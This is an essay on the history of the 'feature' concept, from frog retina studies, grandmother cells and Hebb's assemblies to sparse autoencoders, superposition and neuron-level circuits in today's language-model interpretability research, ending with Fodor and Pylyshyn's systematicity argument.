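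Barlow and the American physiologist Keffer Hartline had both studied the frog's retina, and neither believed much of the 1959 report at first. By the time of Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, however, he was describing the frog's cells as performing "feature extraction", a term from machine pattern recognition. Three years later Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, set out a general theory in five "dogmas":

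1. To understand the nervous system, one should study interactions between cells, rather than anything larger or smaller.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Development and experience both match a neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word can express.
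5. A high rate of impulses in such a neuron means a high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow's fourth dogma assigns each perception to a few cells rather than one. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness was attached. Barlow thought that one cell could not capture everything in a visual scene, so he preferred more numerous "cardinal" cells, named for the rank below pope. A few of them together would describe the scene, much as a few words do.

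Barlow's fifth claim, that a stronger response means more certainty, is harder to test than it looks. Lettvin's group took a stronger response to mean more of a quality, and a recording of the impulses fits either reading. To choose between them, an experimenter would have to find out how later cells use the firing rate.

### The grandmother cell

Around 1969, in a course at MIT, Lettvin told a story about a Russian neurosurgeon who finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or upside down. The surgeon removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he has no concept of his own mother. He remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon then begins studying grandmother cells.

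Lettvin meant this as a joke, but the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. He predicted single neurons for faces, hands, places and other complex things, grouped in specialised areas of cortex. In the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues reported neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces. Gross thinks that Konorski's book, Lettvin's work and talk of grandmother cells had probably prepared them to notice such cells.

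A true grandmother cell would respond to only one face, whatever its size, angle or colour. Most face cells, however, do not meet this definition. Even the most selective usually respond to several faces, though more strongly to some than to others, and different cells are sensitive to different aspects of a face. Gross concludes that a particular grandmother may correspond to a pattern of activity across a group of specialised cells.

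In later recordings from epileptic patients, one neuron responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that it did not respond to pictures of her with her former husband, and did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. "Jennifer Aniston" was therefore at best an approximate label for what the neuron responded to.

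Testing more pictures would help, but a patient has time for only a limited number. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 20 of them. A researcher who shows pictures of 100 chosen at random has about an 18 per cent chance of finding any that the cell responds to. In roughly nine out of ten of those cases, the researcher will find only one, and the cell will seem to stand for one thing even though it responds to 20.

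*Grandmother cells* (2016) found no reported case of a brain injury that took away only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. This is evidence against a compact cluster of cells for each object, because a small stroke could destroy such a cluster. It is weaker evidence against duplicates scattered among other cells, because no natural injury is as selective as Lettvin's surgeon, who had to remove thousands of neurons one by one.

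Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure, while a reply by Roy (2020) disputes that it failed. There is good evidence for highly selective cells, but only poor evidence that any cell stands for exactly one thing.

### Lashley's injuries and Hebb's assemblies

Karl Lashley looked for memories by removing pieces of brain. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes an experiment in which 19 rats learned a maze, Lashley damaged between 14 and 50 per cent of their cortex, and he then tested whether they could still find their way through it. He concluded that the amount of damage mattered, but not its position. In a 1950 review of his career-long search for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, he joked that the evidence sometimes made him feel that "learning is just not possible". According to *Fifty years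 since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he decided that memories are spread within functional areas of the cortex rather than being isolated connections between inputs and outputs.

The maze results are weaker evidence that each memory is spread across many cells than they seem. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own turns. If each of these senses depends on a different part of the cortex, a larger injury will remove more of the rat's cues, even if every memory has a definite place. The loss would also be gradual if each memory were stored in a single cell, with duplicates in other cells scattered across the cortex.

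Lashley went further and doubted that exact connections mattered. He speculated that a surgeon could slice off the cortex, turn it through 180 degrees and let the fibres join up at random, with little effect on behaviour. Roger Sperry, who worked with him for five years, thought that individual neurons and connections had specific functions, according to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*. The frog study supported Sperry. Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and found about three months later that the fibres had grown back to the right regions and layers. This result concerns the optic nerve in frogs rather than memory in rats, but it makes it hard to believe that connections are unimportant throughout the brain.

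Donald Hebb, Lashley's student, explained how a memory could be spread over many cells and still depend on the connections between them. His rule, which *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction* quotes from his 1949 book, is that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some lasting change makes the first cell better at firing the second. If a smell often excites the same five cells, for example, the connections between them grow stronger until three of them can set off the other two. Hebb called such a group a cell assembly. He used Lorente de Nó's idea of closed loops to explain how an assembly could stay active after the smell had gone.

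Hebb located content in a group of cells, the assembly, rather than in a single cell. An assembly can survive the loss of a cell or two, and one cell can belong to several assemblies. If a cell belongs to the assemblies for both smoke and bacon, its firing alone does not show which is active. Hebb left open how much of an assembly has to fire before the content is present, a question that does not arise when a single all-or-none cell carries the content.

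### A memory with no message in it

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, drew a sharper contrast between two theories of memory in *The Perceptron* (1958). In the first, the brain stores a coded version of each stimulus, and someone who knew the code could recover the original, as one develops a photographic negative. In the second, the brain may never record the stimulus at all. Experience changes the connections, which leaves a preference for one response over another. Rosenblatt chose the second theory and called it "connectionist". He listed both Köhler and Rashevsky among the coded-memory theorists, although they had disagreed about nearly everything else. A field that copies the shape of a stimulus stores an image of it, just as a code made of impulses does.

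Rosenblatt's perceptron has a layer of sensory units, a layer of association units wired to them at random, and a few response units. An association unit fires if its excitation minus its inhibition reaches a threshold. This is nearly the rule for a McCulloch-Pitts neuron, except that in a McCulloch-Pitts neuron a single active inhibitory input prevents firing, whatever the excitation. Learning changes how strongly each association unit affects the responses.

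In one version, a unit's effect can decrease as well as increase. Suppose a unit responds to both squares and circles. A lesson about squares raises its effect by 1, and a lesson about circles lowers it by 1. The unit now has the same effect as one that took part in neither lesson, so no one could tell from it that the machine had seen either shape. Yet the lessons as a whole have changed how the machine responds to both.

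This means an observer cannot read the lessons back from such a unit, but one who knows all the connections can still calculate how the machine will respond to any shape. If a trained network has dormant beliefs in its weights, as Chalmers proposes, an inspector may likewise have to find them by working out what the weights would do.

Rosenblatt also predicted a pattern of damage like Lashley's. Removing some association units would barely affect any one memory, but would eventually weaken all of them. The machine could learn to name the colour of a shape on the left and the form of a shape on the right, but Rosenblatt acknowledged that it generally failed at instructions such as "Name the object left of the square", because they require recognising a relation between two things.

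### Four units, sixteen patterns

In the 1980s, a new group of connectionists turned the idea that a representation is spread over many cells into a general theory. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the definition used here in *Distributed Representations* (1986). They agreed with Rosenblatt that a memory has no place of its own, and wrote that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". The connections let the network rebuild a pattern from part of it. A true memory and a plausible invention are therefore the same kind of thing, a pattern that the connections support.

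Their best argument was that such networks generalise without extra machinery. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections also affects every similar pattern, including the one for gorillas. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the association shifts away from the part of the pattern that all apes share and towards the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, a fact attached to the chimpanzee unit would not affect gorillas unless a designer added a way for it to spread.

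Patterns also save units. With four on-off units and one unit per item, a network can represent four items. If each item has its own pattern instead, it can represent 16, counting the pattern in which every unit is off. The saving comes at a price when two items have to be present at once. Here 1 means on, and a unit is on if either item needs it:

| What is present | One unit per item | One pattern per item |
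|---|---|---|
| owl | 1000 | 1100 |
| mouse | 0100 | 0011 |
| snake | 0010 | 1010 |
| frog | 0001 | 0101 |
| owl and mouse | 1100 | 1111 |
| snake and frog | 0011 | 1111 |

Only the local code keeps the two pairs apart. If all 16 patterns are in use, 1111 also stands for a third animal. No choice of patterns can fix this, because 16 items form 120 pairs and four units have only 16 states. The local code avoids the problem by representing only four items, so its 16 states are enough for every combination of them. Researchers who study language models call a version of this trade-off superposition.

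Hinton and colleagues avoided the confusion by giving each role its own group of units. With four units for the hunter and four for the hunted, the eight units can represent any of 256 combinations, and "owl hunts mouse" produces a different pattern from "mouse hunts owl". With only one unit per animal, the owl and mouse units would be on in both cases.

A similar problem arises within a single object. Suppose that ten units represent the columns of a grid and ten more represent its rows. One dot switches on one column unit and one row unit. Two dots usually switch on two of each, which fits two possible arrangements, and the binding problem is that the activity doesn't show which is correct. A separate unit for every square of the grid would solve it, but would take 100 units instead of 20. For a feature with six dimensions, it would take a million units instead of 60. Hinton, in *Lecture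 on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, asks students whether the brain has a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen and, if so, whether it was set aside in advance.

The 1986 chapter offered a compromise called coarse coding, in which each unit covers a large zone that overlaps with many others. The code changes whenever a dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones mean that a moving dot crosses more edges. Accuracy therefore grows with the size of the zones:

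a ∝ n r^(k−1)

Here a is the accuracy, n the number of units, r the radius of the zones and k the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵, or 32, times as accurate. Larger zones make each unit less informative about the dot's position, but the units together locate it more accurately. The scheme fails when dots are crowded. As a rough guide, they need to be about a zone's width apart.

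### What survived of the three premises

The single-cell theorists kept the first premise, that content comes in discrete units, but changed the kind of content. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts had treated a nerve impulse as a proposition. Lettvin's fibres measured how much of a quality was present, and Barlow's high-level neurons stood for something like a word. "Bug" is only a concept until a location is added, which in the frog could come from the position of the fibre's ending on the map. Hebb replaced the single cell with a discrete group of cells, while Rosenblatt denied that memories come as separate items at all. Hinton and colleagues kept discrete content at two levels. A whole pattern of activity stands for an item such as a chimpanzee, and each unit in the pattern stands for a "microfeature" that many items share. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that contents this small often have no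 name in ordinary language.

The second premise, that a unit's content is what makes it fire, survived best. Lettvin's group named their fibres by this rule, and Barlow built it into the term "trigger feature". The link to McCulloch and Pitts is direct, since both co-authored the frog paper, which cites their 1947 work on universals as the study that "set the question". Selfridge also considered usefulness, keeping or replacing a feature demon according to how useful it was to the demons above it.

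Few kept the third premise, that wiring follows logic, in its original form. Selfridge used weighted sums. Rosenblatt cited the 1943 paper as an example of the approach he was leaving, and said he had chosen probability theory over symbolic logic because nobody knows the exact wiring of a brain. He adopted a neuron close to the paper's, but not its claim about content. Hinton and colleagues came nearer to the premise when they described connections as "microinferences" between microfeatures, but these are only plausible inferences, and a stable pattern may violate some of them. Their network represents the proposition that chimpanzees like onions with one pattern for the animal, another for the food, and the connections between them, rather than with a single unit.

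## The feature in today's interpretability research

Smolensky thought the microfeatures of a distributed representation often have no name in ordinary language. Interpretability researchers look for units inside language models that they can name. They call these units features, but not all of them use the word for the same kind of unit.

Williams and colleagues point out another ambiguity in the word "feature". It can refer to a part of the network, such as a neuron, or to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The part is a vehicle and the property is its content. Using one word for both makes it easy to assume that every vehicle has exactly one content, but research has yet to establish whether that is true. From here on, "feature" refers to the vehicle.

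### Neurons, directions, dictionary elements and nodes

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Much of what a layer adds comes from a block of neurons called an MLP, short for "multilayer perceptron", a term that includes Rosenblatt's word. Each neuron in the block computes its activation from the numbers in the stream, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the stream.

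| Sense of "feature" | What the unit is | How many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one cell in an MLP | set by the model's design |
| Direction | any direction in the space of possible activations | unlimited |
| Dictionary element | a direction that a second network has learned, with a rule for when it is active | chosen by the researcher |
| Circuit node | a neuron or dictionary element at one token of one prompt | depends on the prompt |

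Different definitions of a feature can give different counts even in a layer of two neurons. Suppose the activations are 3 and 4. Counting active neurons gives two features, while measuring along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives one, with a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A dictionary that contains this direction can describe the state with a single element, but one without it may need several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes, so if both neurons are active on three tokens of a prompt, a circuit diagram can have six nodes for them.

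A direction also differs from a dictionary element that points the same way. Almost every activation has a nonzero component along a given direction, but a dictionary element has a threshold and stays at zero for most inputs.

Some researchers don't require a feature to be a single direction. Joshi and colleagues define it as any subspace, such as a line, a plane or something larger, and leave it to further evidence to show whether the subspace means anything. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah admits that his team's earlier definition had confused two claims, that features have one dimension and that they can be added together and scaled. He cares more about the second. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, he suggests, it may be more natural to treat the days as one continuous feature than to count each of the infinitely many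 points between them as a separate feature.

### Superposition

Researchers turned from neurons to directions because many neurons seemed impossible to label with a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

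Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Their activations define a point in a plane. Give three features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, multiply the point's two coordinates by those of the feature's direction and add the results:

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
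| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other two readouts are negative, so a later unit that ignores negative numbers recovers the right answer. When features 1 and 2 are active together, their readouts are positive but only half as strong. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none is active. Neuron 1 takes part in all three features, so anyone who recorded it alone would have trouble saying what it represents.

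Such a code needs features that are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then when at least one is active, two or more are active only about 1 per cent of the time. If each is active half the time, that figure is 57 per cent. Language suits the code because any given text leaves out most of the things it could mention. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which allow a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair interferes far less than in two dimensions.

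### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers don't know a model's directions in advance, and even if they did, they could explain the same activations in several ways. In the plane, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same point as features 1 and 2 at strength 2 with feature 3 at strength 1. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favor the explanation with less activity.

It is a second network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. Given an activation vector x, it computes a strength fᵢ for each feature and then tries to rebuild x from the features:

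fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and wᵢ is the list of weights that detects it. The constant b shifts all the activations, and cᵢ acts as a threshold when it is negative. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. In the plane, both explanations reconstruct the point perfectly, but one has a penalty of 2λ and the other 5λ.

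The loss does not measure meaning or what the language model later does with x. Because training ignored each feature's effect on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues used that effect afterwards as a separate check. Their language model had a single layer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

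### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and look for what they have in common, much as the frog experimenters tried objects until a fibre fired. In large studies, a language model does this work. For the neuron labels that Arora and colleagues use, a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron. A second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the description that gave the best predictions became the label.

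A label can predict many of a feature's activations and still describe the feature badly. Anthropic's 2024 update distinguishes specificity, which is how likely the concept is to be present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, which is how likely the feature is to be active when the concept is present. A feature for brain science might fire only on passages about brains but miss most of them. Looking at the passages where a feature fires tests only its specificity.

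To measure sensitivity, the researchers had the language model Claude rate how relevant 160,000 snippets of text were to each of four concepts. One of these, the Golden Gate Bridge, came up too rarely to test. For the other three, the researchers concluded that the labels did not describe the features perfectly. They also found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic.

### From image models to millions of features

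The present search for features took shape in 2020 with *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They also argued that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of neurons that detected dogs.

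In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed that small networks can develop superposition in training if the features they represent are sparse. Bricken and colleagues built on that result in 2023 by applying sparse autoencoders to a language model, and another group independently did the same that year. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When researchers held one feature at a very high value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

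That work produced a dictionary of 13 million features. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah estimated that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them too rare for an autoencoder to find. His estimate assumes that knowing about a coffee shop requires a feature for it. If Claude combines more general features instead, as Hinton and colleagues would have expected, it may not have a feature for the coffee shop.

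### Testing the dictionaries

If the features in a dictionary are the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Bricken and colleagues had been more hopeful because they had found similar features in different models, which they took to suggest that features exist beyond any one model.

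Because the overlap is low, one dictionary cannot be treated as a complete list of features, and a feature's absence from it is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. The other 70 per cent could still be real features. If a layer had a million real features and each run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would share only about 13 per cent of the features they found.

A larger dictionary also tends to split features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text. Williams and colleagues say that researchers have no principled way to choose between such decompositions, and doubt that a single correct one exists. Splitting may be harmless, just as a map can show a country as a single shape or as a set of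 provinces, but it means that the number of concepts in a model is partly the researcher's choice.

Absorption is more troublesome. A feature may seem to mark words that start with S but fail to activate on "short", because a more specific feature activates instead. The activity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "short" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with S and one for the rest of the word. A dictionary with those two directions needs a total activity of 2. A dictionary with a single direction for their sum needs only √2, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the activation equally well. The second dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though its S feature doesn't activate on "short". A safety monitor that watched for one feature could miss cases for the same reason.

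In a 2025 test, autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced features whose automatic labels scored about as well as labels for a trained model. Joshi and colleagues cite the result as a warning about such scores. One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A token for "France" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so a feature can respond to "France" even if the network has learned nothing. Some features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a high label score isn't reliable evidence of this, because features that don't reflect it can score about as well.

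Sparse autoencoders also did poorly against simpler methods. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform them, and cite two comparisons from 2025. In the first, the best way to steer a model towards a concept was to ask for it in the prompt. For detecting a concept, taking the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracting the average on texts without it worked better than sparse autoencoders. In the second, probes trained on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes under difficult conditions, such as few examples or noisy labels.

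These are fair tests of a tool for finding something specific. But an autoencoder can also find concepts that nobody thought to look for, while a supervised method needs someone to choose the concept and supply examples. Anthropic is still developing autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a "turn-averaged" version in June.

### The return to neurons

Some researchers began to suspect that the field had abandoned neurons too early. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to find the most influential neurons or features and 40 new pairs to test them.

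They tested each circuit in two ways. First, they replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with that unit's average. If the model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before, the circuit was faithful. Then they did the same to the units inside the circuit. If the preference disappeared, the circuit was complete. Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests and were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

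Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse, partly because they measured the output of the MLP, where each number mixes contributions from all the neurons and so does not correspond to any one of them. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

They then turned to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. The groups matched those that Anthropic had found in a different model using learned features. The match is weak evidence on its own, since the researchers picked neurons by their labels and knew which groups to expect. Interventions provide better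 evidence. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of the other groups also had the expected effects, except that changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. For most of their 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only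 about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata also retracts the example of the car feature among the dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, so it was not a hidden car feature. When he retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern design but the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network.

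He explains most apparent mixtures as growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last triggers share no obvious property. If such a neuron detects one thing, only its history unites its triggers, and someone who sees only the present triggers still faces a disjunction. Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore reflects a change in standards as well as better tools and newer models.

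Bricken and colleagues had already shown that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two triggers. Cammarata can accept this, since he also expects a network with limited capacity to use coarser categories. But he expects a neuron's triggers to be related, and in this example pairing A with C or D would give the same loss. The example leaves out any similarity between the situations, so it can't be used to judge whether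 real neurons group related things.

In November 2026 his colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from an arbitrary passage than from one about Utah. More impressively, the descriptions helped to produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues still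 found some truly polysemantic neurons.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this sparsity holds across 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs to keep its loss within the same 2.9 per cent falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone inspecting a larger model neuron by neuron would have more of them to read.

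### What a neuron adds

Labels usually describe what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its automatic label doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

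They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. The fact is therefore distributed across many neurons, as Lashley would have predicted, but the parts of its representation can still be labeled individually.

None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of 32 layers adds the contributions of 14,336 neurons to it. She also thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons are good units for following a computation, but researchers will still need directions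 to read the stream between layers.

### The three premises today

Interpretability research still assumes that content comes in discrete units, but in a weaker form. A feature varies in strength instead of being all-or-none, and its label usually names a concept, such as Texas, rather than a proposition. A feature may even be continuous, as with the days of the week.

Much of the apparent support for discrete units also comes from the methods. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of separate features for any input, even activations from a random network. Arora and colleagues say that tracing a circuit requires "discrete units of analysis". McCulloch gave a similar reason in 1948 when he said he took the impulse as his unit because it let him count. Both are good reasons to use units, but neither is evidence that a network's content is divided the same way.

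The documented sources for today's idea of a feature are researchers who opposed the view that single cells represent concepts. Arora and colleagues cite Paul Smolensky's 1986 work for the idea that concepts need not line up with individual neurons. Smolensky used the idea for the same purpose, so it meets the standard for inheritance. Features also resemble McCulloch's discrete units, but that resemblance does not meet the standard.

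Researchers still label features on the premise that a unit's content is what makes it fire, but they no longer rely on that premise alone. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues already required a feature's effects to agree with its label. Tigges and colleagues now look first at what a neuron does in a circuit, and treat any similarity among the texts that activate it as secondary. A neuron's label can miss its role in the circuit. One neuron in the Dallas circuit is labelled "words ending in 'un'", but Arora and colleagues place it in the group that makes the model say "Austin". Under the 1943 rule, the John neuron would have a strange content, something like "password cracker or Gospel author". Its effect suggests a simpler content, which also fits Millikan's emphasis on use.

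This premise could easily have arisen twice independently, since anyone who can record a unit and vary its input is likely to name the unit after whatever activates it. Today's researchers share the word "feature" with Barlow, but without a citation linking their labelling to the 1943 paper or the frog study, the similarity does not show that they inherited the practice.

McCulloch and Pitts also held that physical relations among units match logical relations among contents. Researchers now look for a similar match in circuits, such as a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". But the connections in a transformer have graded weights, and the path runs through many neurons. Researchers have to discover the match by experiment, since it no longer follows from a theorem.

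The experiments on subject-verb agreement raise the problem of the two nets for "p, and either q or r" in a new form. They involve only one network, whose wiring is known, yet researchers can describe the same behaviour equally well using neurons or about the same number of autoencoder features. If each unit represented a separate idea, the network would contain two different sets of ideas, depending on the method.

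Part of the formal vocabulary descends from McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper. Bricken and colleagues compare some groups of features to finite state automata, because one feature can make a token more likely, which then activates another feature. The theory of such automata grew out of Stephen Kleene's analysis of McCulloch-Pitts nets, published in 1956. The theory describes sequences of states but does not specify what any state means.

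### Features as working hypotheses

Most interpretability researchers could answer these objections by saying that they never claimed to have found the model's true ideas. Bricken and colleagues explicitly leave open whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient description. They call a set of features useful if people can describe when each one is active, if each one's effects fit that description, and if the features together explain a good part of what the layer does. Olah adds that an imperfect theory can still be productive, and expects the definitions to change. Williams and colleagues defend a similar attitude on philosophical grounds. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one, and interpretability researchers could likewise choose whichever units best support prediction and control.

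This is a good defence when the hypotheses can fail. The "state" group in the Dallas circuit had a plausible label, but changing the group did not change the model's top answer, which counts against the role the researchers had given it. McCulloch and Pitts had no comparable test for the claim that a neuron's firing is a proposition. The units also have practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their triggers and effects steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

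Intervention leaves more room for error about a feature's content. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Two accounts of a feature may predict the same result for every intervention tried so far. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. The group might stand for the state of Texas, or for the kind of text in which Texan names appear. Both accounts predict that result, and choosing between them would require a prompt for which their predictions differ.

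## From features to propositions and beliefs

Suppose the features for "dog", "man" and "bites" are all active in a language model. The list of active features is the same whether the input is "dog bites man" or "man bites dog", though one may be true and the other false. A proposition arranges its concepts in a definite way, and the list doesn't specify that arrangement. Even if we knew the arrangement, we still wouldn't know whether the model believes the proposition or is only writing a story. Williams and colleagues list as an open question in interpretability how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. Critics of connectionism asked much the same question in the 1980s.

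### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that connectionist networks could not close this gap. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
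3. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents it.
4. The two abilities go together because the two states consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part contributes the same content to both.
5. The representing states of a connectionist network have no such parts. They only cause one another.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent things, though a network of neurons might still implement it.

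They supported the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The memoriser might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a gap no native speaker has. They were also prepared to bet that most animal thought is systematic. If it were not, some animals could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

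The fifth premise rests on a comparison of two machines. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "A and B" appears, it writes "A". The expression "A" is part of "A and B", and the machine works by detecting that part. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". It makes the same inference, but neither node is part of the other, and erasing the labels would not change how the network behaves.

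The 1943 nets are machines of the second kind. McCulloch and Pitts matched physical relations among cells to logical relations among propositions, and a cell for "A and B" fires only after the cells for A and B. But nothing physical in their nets corresponds to a part of a proposition, such as "dog" in "dog bites man", so the cell for that proposition need have nothing in common with the cell for "man bites dog".

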